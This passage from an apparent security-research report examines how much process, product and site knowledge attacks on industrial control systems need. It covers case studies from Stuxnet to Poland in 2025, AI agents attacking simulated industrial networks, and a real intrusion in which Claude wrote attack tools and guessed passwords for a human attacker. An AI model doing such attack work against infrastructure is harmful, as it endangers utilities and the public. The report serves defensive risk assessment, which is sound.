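Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, took more knowledge than any other attack described here. The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges with fragile rotors that spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute. The centrifuges were connected in groups of 164, called cascades. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) compared the malware's code with the plant's design and found two separate attacks on the rotors.

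The older attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Centrifuges at Natanz failed so often that Iranian engineers had built an unusual system to isolate the broken ones and release the excess gas. The attackers had to know how this system worked and stop it from responding. They also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room during the attack. Langner remarked on how detailed the attackers' intelligence seemed to be.

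Langner doubts that the attackers could have learned all this by studying computers and network traffic at Natanz, and thinks they drew on people who had sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment before. But he worked out much of the plant's design, which he had assumed was top secret, from Iranian television footage and official photographs that showed the operators' screens. It helped that he already had the malware and knew what to look for.

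Natanz's one-off design protected it for a few years at most. Langner speculates that Iran designed the pressure controls between 2003 and 2006. Someone submitted a copy of the malware to a public virus-checking service in 2007, so if Langner is right, the attackers had learned to defeat the system within four years of its design, and perhaps within one.

The attackers almost certainly needed to practise. Langner infers that they tested the malware on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. The tests may have taken place at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), a New York Times story published in The Hindu, cites unnamed intelligence and military experts who said that Israel had run centrifuges there that were virtually identical to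 Iran's. No document could have replaced these tests, and few attackers could build such a test site.

The pressure attack was also fragile. Langner thinks that almost any change to the plant's configuration would have made the attack do nothing or crash the controller. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each cascade. In 2009 the attackers switched to a much simpler attack, which sped the rotors up and slowed them down. This attack suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour at a time, which an experienced engineer would eventually have noticed. A security company came across this version in 2010.

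How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which was more than the usual breakage, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges undetected, and that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost.

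If that estimate is right, an attacker who didn't mind being discovered could have done the job for less than half the price. They would still have had to understand centrifuges, but could have skipped much of the work that Green and colleagues found laborious.

### Two blackouts in Ukraine

The attack that cut off power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 needed much less specialised knowledge. The attackers logged in remotely with genuine staff credentials and disconnected the supply through the utilities' own control systems. As Green and colleagues note, an operator's screen lets an intruder control equipment just as the staff do, and usually includes a diagram of the process. The engineers who set up the screens had already matched each label to the right device, so the attackers didn't have to.

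The attackers did consider how people would respond. Green and colleagues report that the attackers jammed the phone lines of a call centre where customers could have reported the outage. Those reports would have helped the utilities compare their control data with what was really happening.

The outages lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek. An article in The Christian Science Monitor attributes the quick recovery to operators who were used to running the grid by hand. It also argues that the attackers could have caused serious long-term damage by going one step further with the equipment they had already reached. They may not have known how, or may have wanted only a blackout.

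A year later, attackers linked to the same group used malware called Crashoverride, or Industroyer, to cut power at a substation in Kyiv. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the intrusion from logs and recovered files.

| Date in 2016 | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| January | Possibly sent the emails that first got them into the office network |
| October at the latest | Had established themselves in the office network |
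| 1 December | Created accounts on a computer connected to the control network |
| 12 December | Tried one administrator password on more than 100 named computers in the control network |
| 16–17 December | Copied the malware to the computers that could reach the substation's equipment |
| 17 December | Cut the power |

The attackers caused a blackout 16 days after their first recorded foothold in the control network. They may have learned some of what they needed earlier, from the office network, since they already had a list of computer names when they tried the password. Slowik considers their methods of breaking in so ordinary that they would "immediately be recognizable even to a junior penetration tester", a beginner at testing companies' security.

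The malware itself required more expertise. It could send commands in four industrial protocols, but all four have published specifications, so the attackers didn't have to decode a vendor's secret format. They still had to find out which protocol each piece of equipment used, and most parts of the malware needed a file of settings for the target, such as the addresses that controlled the circuit breakers. They probably collected this site knowledge inside the utility. The servers they used as a base seem to have been historians, which are connected to much of the other equipment.

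Despite this preparation, the effect was small. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of notes on past attacks, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts for one hour, or a fifth of Kyiv's consumption. The cruder 2015 attack left some customers without power for much longer.

The attackers probably meant the blackout to prepare for physical damage, according to a later analysis by Dragos. After cutting the power, they tried and failed to disable the protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Slowik explained in the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* that he inferred the plan to cause damage from the tools and the order in which the attackers used them, so that plan is less certain than the blackout itself.

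According to SecurityWeek, the tool for disabling the relays exploited a flaw that was already public. For that part of the attack, at least, the attackers had good information about the product, but they still couldn't make the tool work when they used it.

### Triton

The Triton attackers had to learn a proprietary protocol that the manufacturer had not published. In 2017 they reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, a set of Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. The controllers use the protocol to communicate with engineers' computers, and the attackers had reverse engineered enough of it to write malware that communicated with the controllers directly.

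In *TRITON* (2018), Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano of the security firm Nozomi Networks tried to find out how hard this had been by doing it themselves. They got software and documents from the manufacturer's website, online forums, plant owners and experts willing to help, and bought controller parts on sites such as eBay and Alibaba. The hardware required a budget of $5,000 to $10,000. They never found the right cables, but connecting two circuit boards directly worked.

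The manufacturer's engineering software contained nearly everything needed to understand the protocol, and its files came with descriptions of what each one did. The researchers concluded that creating Triton had not required the resources of a state.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The researchers started from a copy of Triton, which already contained the attackers' own work on the protocol, and they had help from plant owners that a criminal could not ask for. They also didn't have to break into a plant. But they show that a determined outsider can learn an undocumented industrial product for the price of a used car if parts are for sale. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* says that more than 15,000 sites use this safety system, which helps explain why its parts were for sale.

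The attackers took much longer to reach the computer used to program the safety system. OT Security Notes estimates that they entered the company's office network in 2014 and reached that computer in mid-2017. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that several security lapses made the breach possible.

In August 2017 the attackers loaded their code into the controllers. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed, and the investigation exposed the intrusion. Dan Scali, who led the investigation for the security firm FireEye, thought the shutdown might not have been fully intentional, according to Cyber Security Hub.

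Triton therefore supports the premise that mistakes on live equipment alert the operators, which is part of the argument that scarcity is a real limit. But a shortage of documents doesn't seem to have caused the mistake. The attackers knew the protocol well enough to load their code, which then failed on the real system. They might have found the error with more testing on controllers of their own.

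Nobody knows whether the Triton attackers also understood the chemical process. Di Pinto and colleagues found that the final part of the malware, which would have changed how the safety system behaved, was missing. The researchers wrote a replacement that ran on their own controller, but that controller had no plant attached. Triton is good evidence that attackers can acquire product knowledge, but not that they can acquire process knowledge.

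### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, attributes the attacks to a single attacker. CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with Russian intelligence, but two security firms named a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

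The effects varied widely, and they don't match the amount of preparation.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that let the grid company monitor and operate each site remotely. They needed only basic knowledge of each product. They logged in with default passwords, then loaded corrupted firmware, deleted files or reset the devices, depending on the make. They changed passwords and network addresses to slow down repairs, as the attackers of American water systems did seven months later. One of the firmware files was a version that none of the farms used, so the attackers probably got it elsewhere. They also seem to have automated part of the work.

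Some of the operators' computers didn't use the default password, and that stopped the attackers, who tried to guess the right one, failed, and left those computers undamaged. The American agency CISA, in *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, describes default passwords as a weakness that isn't limited to specific vendors. A mix of different products slows an attacker down less when owners leave the default passwords in place.

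The farms lost their connection to the grid company but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, though the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

The larger of the two heat plants supplies almost half a million customers, and its network showed signs of intrusion as early as March. The intruders showed interest in computers with "scada" in their names, took screenshots and stole passwords. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same attacker was behind the activity in spring and in late 2025. On the day of the attack, the attackers sent a wiper to the plant's office computers. Security software halted it on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and a second attempt also failed. The months of access and reconnaissance led to no interruption in service.

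At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, the attackers needed only a week of reconnaissance. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they got in through a wind farm. From its mobile router they entered a private network belonging to the grid company, where they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route. Finding the route took persistence and a good understanding of networks, but no knowledge of how to run a heat plant.

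Once inside, they scanned for industrial equipment, and on Christmas Day they connected to three Siemens PLCs. Four days later they stopped PLCs of three Siemens models and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. They also disabled ten network devices. They failed to reach a group of motor drives, probably because they tried the usual network port and didn't know the plant had configured a different one.

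The operators began recovery about half an hour after the disruption started, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs and reloaded the programs from backups. The plant's customers never lost heat or electricity.

### How well process comprehension explains the cases

The cases fit Green and colleagues' prediction. The attackers who knew little about the physical process caused disruption that operators noticed quickly. Only Stuxnet, whose creators understood the process very well, seems to have damaged equipment for months without the victims knowing why. The attempt to damage Kyiv's substation failed, and the Triton attackers exposed themselves before they had any clearly intended effect on the process.

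This support is weaker than it looks. The prediction is partly true by definition, since an attacker can't hide a change from operators without knowing what the operators look at. It also concerns whether an attack is obvious, not how much harm it does.

For an attacker who only wants an outage, its length matters more, and the crude attacks caused short ones. Ukrainian utilities restored power within six hours in 2015 and about an hour in 2016, and the Polish heat plant's outage was also short. But the Polish attackers also showed a way to delay recovery that requires only knowledge of the product, not of the industrial process. A controller with corrupted firmware may need replacing, and if an attacker destroyed more controllers than the manufacturer had in stock, sites could be without them for a long time.

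The attackers got most of their site knowledge from inside the target. In Kyiv and at the smaller Polish heat plant, they collected it in days or weeks. The intruders who took operating procedures from Littleton's utility were presumably after the same kind of information. None of this was in public documents, but that didn't stop them. In the cases with a known timeline, especially Triton, breaking in took most of the time.

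The failures had various causes, including untested code, security software and a changed password. Only the missed motor drives resulted from something like missing documentation. For the more ambitious attacks, the scarcest resource seems to have been a realistic place to practise. Stuxnet's creators apparently had one, but the attackers in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia either lacked one or didn't use it well enough.

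### Attacks that nobody knows about

These conclusions all come from attacks that somebody discovered, and those may not be typical. Suppose twenty groups set out to damage a plant and eighteen gave up because they couldn't work out the process. Investigators would know of two attacks, both by groups that had learned enough to try. Hardly anyone would hear of the eighteen failures, which would be the best evidence that knowledge limits attackers.

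Attacks that stop short occasionally leave a trace. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye found the Triton group inside another facility's industrial network. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a group in that position is still learning, has given up, or is waiting for orders.

Investigators can also miss attacks that succeed. The smaller Polish heat plant was undergoing maintenance that day, and its owner first blamed the contractor's engineers for the shutdown. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks, and it then needed more than three months to work out what had happened. If the attackers had struck only that plant, the shutdown might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

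The older version of Stuxnet is a more worrying example, because it required the most knowledge and was the hardest to recognise. Antivirus companies had a copy from 2007 but didn't identify it until about six years later. Langner thinks they might never have identified it without the cruder version that followed. Centrifuges at Natanz already broke so often that extra failures didn't prove sabotage.

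The two gaps bias the record in opposite directions. Missing abandoned attempts would make attacks look easier than they are, while missing hidden successes would make deep knowledge look rarer than it is. Crude attacks are probably overrepresented, since victims notice them at once. Most of the recorded attacks also come from groups that investigators link to states. These groups can hire specialists and work patiently for years, so the record is poor evidence of what less skilled attackers could do with the same knowledge.

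### Knowledge needed and effect achieved

The ratings of knowledge in this table are judgements based on the investigations above.

| Attack | Product knowledge | Site knowledge | Process knowledge | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, pressure attack (by 2007) | Deep | Deep | Deep | Unknown | Small changes to the plant could disable it |
| Stuxnet, speed attack (2009–2010) | Deep | Considerable | Considerable | May have broken about 1,000 centrifuges | Easier to notice; a security company found it |
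| Ukraine, 2015 | Little | Some, mostly supplied by the utilities' own systems | Little | Blackouts of up to six hours | Staff restored power by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Considerable | Considerable | Some | A fifth of Kyiv's consumption cut for an hour | The attack on the protective relays failed |
| Triton, 2017 | Deep | Some | Unknown | One plant shut down safely, perhaps by accident | Faulty code exposed the intrusion |
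| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Some, for several makes | Little | Little | At least 30 sites lost remote control but kept generating | Changed passwords protected some computers |
| Larger Polish heat plant, 2025 | Little | Considerable, mostly about the office network | None | None | Security software stopped the wiper |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Some, for several makes | Some, from a week of reconnaissance | Little | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly; heating continued | Missed the motor drives; operators had backups |

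## AI agents in industrial tests and real intrusions

The most direct evidence about AI attackers comes from experiments in which researchers let a model attack an industrial network, or something built to resemble one. They usually do this on a cyber range, a simulated network for safely testing attack and defence skills. The intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, adds evidence from a real network.

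### Cooling Tower

AISI tests models on an industrial range called Cooling Tower and an office-network range called The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, though part of the route runs through ordinary IT. The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

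On both ranges, the agent starts with a foothold in the network and gets no human help. It can read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt, about as much text as 800 books. AISI published the results below between April and July 2026, the last of them jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart.

| Model | The Last Ones (office network) | Cooling Tower (industrial) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Finished 0 of 10 attempts; 16 steps on average | Not finished |
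| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Finished 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | Not finished; stuck in the IT part |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Finished 1 of 10; 17 steps on average | No published result |

The early version's failure on Cooling Tower is poor evidence that scarce documentation protects industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so the result doesn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking OT. The model was also an internal checkpoint, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Anthropic gave selected organisations a much stronger version.

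AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the later version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, so at least one model can complete an attack on a simulated industrial network. The model finished in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It finished the office range twice as often, but with only ten attempts on each range, that difference could easily be chance.

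AISI doesn't seem to have reported where the other seven attempts stopped. Even that would not settle why they failed because, as AISI notes, one can't tell from where an agent stalls whether it lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan. On an industrial range, it may also have stalled because it didn't know enough about the equipment.

Even a low success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 83%. Cost would hardly matter, since AISI put a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that price, one attempt at each of 200 similar networks would cost $17,000, or $170,000 with a model ten times as expensive. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

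The best models have since become much better at attacking office networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network, despite its name, with no planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but adds that a setup error gave the model a head start.

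The strongest models in December would therefore probably get past the IT sections that stopped a model in April. AISI doesn't seem to have published Cooling Tower results for these models, so three in ten probably understates what AI can now do on Cooling Tower.

AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards against hacking for the Zero Energy test. An attacker usually can't remove the safeguards from a closed model, but can remove them from an open-weight one, which anyone may download and modify. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, narrowed the gap a little, but it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

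### Industrial laboratories

The consulting firm Booz Allen reported stronger results on industrial equipment in October 2026, after testing AI models on unfamiliar systems in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. They got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The attackers in Kyiv in 2016 took 16 days from foothold to blackout, though they had a real utility to explore and had to avoid discovery.

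The models seem to have learned the site's layout as they went, which weakens the case for relying on an attacker's ignorance of a particular site. The test is weaker evidence about obscure products, since a system can be unfamiliar because nobody has told the model how engineers set it up, even if every device in it is a popular make with a manual online. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' PLCBench experiment had no description of the protocol and succeeded far less often. But the two tests used different models, equipment and goals, so the gap between their success rates can't show how much documentation matters.

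*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Frenos of how well AI models plan attacks, rather than execute them. Frenos researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for the steps to a specific objective. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers classed as frontier models, succeeded in 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5%.

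Frenos gave the models facts about the target, so these scores measure how well the models used those facts, not whether they could have found them. Three models used them very well. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the low-scoring ones lacked skill or refused more often. Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks sound can still fail, for example because a pump has been replaced since the drawings were made.

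AI companies also test their models for hacking skills and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new releases. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has sections on hacking puzzles, exploiting known software flaws, a cyber range and tests by three outside organisations, including AISI. A model could do well in most of these categories without knowing anything about PLCs.

### A simulated water plant

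In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to attack a detailed model of a water treatment plant. The aim was to help security teams, who re-create known attacks to test whether their defences would detect them, and repeat the tests after making changes. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours.

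People supplied much of the expertise. PNNL's researchers decided what to attack and built the software that let Claude act on the network, including ready-made tools for some steps. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that the researchers call the system ALOHA and hope to release it as open source eventually. If they do, others could use the tools without building them again.

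Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude also received documents about the plant, but prompts and tools written by people who know a plant can contain much of the same information. Claude was reported to have taken the initiative only once, in ordinary IT. When a tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, Claude found another known method. Windows is among the best-documented products in the world, so we can't infer from this what Claude would have done if a tool for an obscure PLC had failed.

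The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has long since surpassed, and is still good evidence that AI speeds up attacks that experts already understand. It did not test whether AI can learn how an unknown plant works.

### AI in real intrusions

In the Mexican case, the human attacker doesn't seem to have been looking for industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos examined more than 350 of those connected with the utility, most of which were malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker had Claude plan the intrusion and write the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

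The attacker, who showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT), asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Within hours, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between OT and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target without being prompted.

Claude then used the vendor's documentation and other public sources to compile a list of likely passwords, including defaults and others based on information about the utility. SecurityWeek reports that two rounds of automated guessing failed and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached any control system.

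Claude recognised the product from its training or from text on the server, and could look up whatever it didn't know. It couldn't get past the password, which the utility had chosen and no manual would have contained. Scarce documentation would have offered little protection if the utility had kept a default password, because the attacker might then have been able to control equipment through a page that engineers had already labelled, as in Ukraine in 2015.

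Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program, and kept improving it as parts failed. This trial and error is easy on an office network, where a failed script usually breaks nothing. Dragos concluded that the AI had used well-known hacking techniques unusually quickly, and that investigators had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it had no commercial reason to understate the danger.

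Less detail is available about AI's role in other attacks on OT, such as those on Siemens S7 controllers. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a trade group's report that cites CISA warnings about AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers. According to the report, these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet. People may have chosen the targets and run the scripts themselves. There seems to be no public record of an AI agent choosing an industrial target and damaging or stopping its equipment without human direction.

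### What the tests leave out

The tests probably include too little obscure equipment. Engineers have to know how a PLC behaves to simulate it, so simulated ranges are much easier to build from open protocols and well-understood products. Laboratories that use real hardware can buy only what is for sale. A controller with only a dozen units in existence is unlikely to appear in either, although scarce documentation should protect such devices best.

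AISI's ranges also lack defenders, so an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, because models may soon solve every range that is vulnerable but passive. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on office-style networks and found that they left warning signals when they faced defences and that their results varied a lot between runs. However, Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse what they find without necessarily triggering alerts. Both could be true if agents trigger fewer alerts while exploring than they do once they start to interfere.

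Tests without defenders probably understate how much documentation matters, because an agent without it has to experiment, and defenders can notice the failed attempts. An agent with the manual might send one correct message to a PLC, while an agent without it might send fifty wrong ones first. Both would succeed on an undefended test range, where the second agent would just spend a few more dollars on tokens. In a monitored plant, defenders might stop it by its third message.

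Because attacks on real plants have physical consequences, simulated tests could overstate or understate the risk from AI attackers. Researchers can reset a simulation after a mistake, whereas Forescout's researchers ruined their PLC. But a mistake that halts a real plant may achieve all that an attacker wants. Sabin points out that unexpected traffic can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack might disrupt a service. A test range would usually record such an attack as a failure.

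Most tests also end when the agent reaches its objective, but the harm depends on what happens afterwards. In a SANS Institute survey cited by The IT Nerd, only 15% of respondents thought their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The crude attacks described earlier did limited harm partly because crews could take over by hand. If most organisations can do that for only two days, an attacker may be able to cause a long outage without understanding the plant, provided that repairs take more than two days.

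### A test that would isolate documentation

None of these tests gave the same agent the same industrial task with and without the documents. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run.

Suppose researchers built a range that copied Alder Valley's pumping system and asked an agent to stop the hill tank from filling. The agent would start inside the control network, so that it couldn't fail in office IT as Mythos Preview did. The PLC would use Modbus, which models know from training, in half the runs and an invented protocol in the other half. Within each half, the agent would have the protocol's manual in only some runs. It would have no internet access, so that it couldn't download the Modbus manual in the runs meant to exclude it.

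The invented protocol would have to be no harder to use than Modbus. Otherwise, researchers might attribute a model's failures to the protocol's rarity when the cause was its difficulty, a problem that also complicated the tests with esoteric programming languages. They could change Modbus's command numbers, rearrange the parts of its messages and rename everything, then make the same changes in the manual. A model might still recognize Modbus, so they should also test a protocol with an original design.

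The three views of scarce documentation predict different results. The percentages here are made up to show the patterns.

| Protocol and manual | Scarcity is a real limit | The limit can be removed | Documentation is the wrong thing to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus, with manual | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Modbus, without manual | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Invented protocol, with manual | 30% | 75% | 40% |
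| Invented protocol, without manual | 10% | 60% | 35% |

The third row is the most informative. If agents with a manual did nearly as well on the invented protocol as on Modbus, thin training data would barely hinder an attacker who could find the manual. The last row would show whether agents can manage without one. A result of 75% with the manual and 10% without would mean that keeping a manual secret works until an attacker steals it.

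If all four results were similar, something other than product documentation would be deciding the outcome. It could be knowledge of the site, so the researchers should repeat the runs and give the agent the contractor's address list. They should also test the agent with an alarm that ends the attempt after a few invalid messages, because an agent that succeeds without a manual only when allowed unlimited mistakes has not shown that it could attack a working plant.

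Ten attempts per condition, as in AISI's tests, would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%, the researchers would need about 42 runs per condition. The four conditions in the table would therefore take 168 runs, or about $14,000 at AISI's price for Opus 4.6. Adding the address list and the alarm as variables would quadruple the number of conditions and bring the cost to about $57,000.

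Much of the equipment already exists. The US Department of Energy has a testing system called Stormbreaker that lets users change one component at a time, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect on a model. A version with real hardware could use a SANS Institute range that Computer Weekly describes as having close to 70 physical industrial devices, built for an exercise in defending an energy provider. Researchers could put a small computer in front of each PLC to translate between the invented protocol and the real one.

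Researchers would need several invented protocols, perhaps five, because a single one might be unusually easy to guess. They should also record why each agent failed, distinguishing agents that misread the manual from those that understood it but chose the wrong pump.

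## Whether knowledge of one site carries over to the next

An attacker who has disrupted one plant has to redo some of the work to repeat the attack elsewhere. How much they have to redo largely determines how many systems they can reach.

### Effort per product and effort per site

Leaving aside the work of breaking in, a simple formula for the attacker's effort is:

total effort = (number of products × effort per product) + (number of sites × effort per site)

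Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers want to disrupt 1,000 sites that use 40 products between them. Suppose also that learning each product takes four person-weeks and learning each site takes two.

| | Products | Sites | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 160 | 2,000 | 2,160 |
| Product effort falls by 90% | 16 | 2,000 | 2,016 |
| Site effort falls by 90% | 160 | 200 | 360 |
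| Both fall by 90% | 16 | 200 | 216 |

If a leak of every manufacturer's manuals cut the effort of learning the products by 90%, the attackers would save less than 7% of their total work. For attacks on many sites, missing manuals may therefore matter much less than missing knowledge of each site.

When few sites share a product, learning the product can take more work than learning the sites. Each product in the example has 25 sites, so learning it would have to take more than 50 weeks to outweigh the site work. Forescout's researchers needed about half that for the most complex systems they studied. But for one of Wieczorek's systems, which is used at only twelve sites, the threshold is 24 weeks, so a good manual might save an attacker about as much work as the documents from all twelve sites.

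Product knowledge also matters more when an attack needs little site knowledge. If half a day per site were enough, the 1,000 sites would take 100 person-weeks and the 40 products would take 160. The attacks on Polish wind and solar farms were probably close to this case, unlike the attack on the smaller heat plant, which took a week of reconnaissance.

The formula assumes that attackers have to cover every product, but they can usually choose which ones to attack. GovAI's blackout scenario requires dozens to hundreds of targets, and an attacker looking for 200 sites could skip the rare products. Rarity would then protect only the sites that have rare equipment.

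### How uniform the equipment is

Robert M. Lee of Dragos has warned for years that industrial equipment is becoming more alike. Like Cary and Cebul, he considered variety a natural defence against attacks on many sites. But in a 2019 essay he wrote that this variety was declining because manufacturers were buying one another and settling on common technology, under pressure from customers.

In *Securing Operational Technology*, Lee (2024) told the US Congress that common software, protocols and facility designs now let attackers reuse their tools. His main example was Pipedream, a toolkit that can affect devices in several industries. Investigators found it before anyone had used it.

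Market figures support part of Lee's account. The research firm Global Market Insights estimates that the five largest PLC makers had 77% of the market in 2025, with Siemens at about 20%. The equipment is more varied than these shares suggest, because each maker sells several product families. Annual sales are also weak evidence about controllers installed fifteen years ago.

Counting manufacturers can also hide similarities, because competitors often use the same components. Many PLC makers build CODESYS software into their products so that engineers can program them. According to Microsoft's *Multiple high severity vulnerabilities in CODESYS V3 SDK could lead to RCE* (2023), CODESYS works with about 1,000 device types from more than 500 manufacturers, and several million devices use it. Drives & Controls' *Microsoft discovers flaws that could affect 1,000s of PLCs* lists ABB, Bosch Rexroth,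 Eaton and Hitachi among its users.

An attacker who understood CODESYS would already understand part of each of these products, although each maker combines it with different hardware. Learning 40 products that share a component could take much less than 40 times the effort of learning one.

The market for solar inverters, which convert a panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses, is also concentrated. The trade publication pv Europe reports that twelve companies had 85% of the world market in 2023. Many manufacturers and installers have remote access to small solar systems. An attacker who took over that access might reach thousands of installations without learning about each one.

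Controllers that run as software on standard computers could make factories more alike. ABI Research, another market-research firm, reports that Siemens, Honeywell and ABB have launched such products, but that open systems of this kind made up less than 1% of new PLC installations in 2025. If a PLC lasts fifteen years, owners replace about 7% of them each year. At the 2025 share, open systems would therefore replace fewer than one in 1,000 installed PLCs annually.

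### Site work that repeats

Integrators adapt each installation to its site, but they and the manufacturers also reuse their own work.

Manufacturers supply libraries of function blocks, and engineers copy the same blocks into programs at many sites. *PCaaD* showed on widely used PLCs that someone who knows a library can recognise its blocks in an unfamiliar controller and interpret some of their data. Some knowledge that seems specific to a site is therefore knowledge of a product. At Alder Valley Water, an attacker might learn this way that a block converts a sensor reading into a water level, but probably not that the sensor is in the hill tank.

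Passwords can carry over as well. CERT Polska had information that companies in the renewable energy industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several facilities, so one stolen password may give access to many sites. The Polish attackers seem to have hoped for such reuse at the smaller heat plant. CERT Polska found that they tried to log in to its firewall with a username linked to a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable sites. That attempt and another three days later both failed.

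Attackers can also put what they have learned into software. Lee's essay gives the example of the malware used in Kyiv in 2016, which automated work the attackers had done by hand a year earlier. They could have reused it at other substations with the same protocols, but only after collecting each one's settings.

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* draws a similar distinction. Standardised configurations let attackers repeat an attack at site after site, but to disrupt operations, the attackers in Poland would have needed either deeper knowledge of particular sites or the same access at many more sites at once. An attacker who knows little about each site can therefore still disrupt operations if enough sites are open to the same simple attack.

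### Many copies of one model

AI could reduce both kinds of effort and also help attackers finish the remaining work sooner. The 2,160 person-weeks in the example would take one specialist more than 40 years. If 1,000 copies of a model each worked at the specialist's pace, they could finish in about six weeks. Forty copies would each spend four weeks learning one product and writing notes, and then all 1,000 would each spend two weeks on a different site.

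In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between studying one valuable target closely and attacking millions of victims in the same way. They expect language models to let attackers do both. Like Strahan, they think AI could make rare products worth attacking. Breaking into an application with 10,000 users takes less work than breaking into one with ten million, but more than a thousandth as much, so criminals have concentrated on popular applications.

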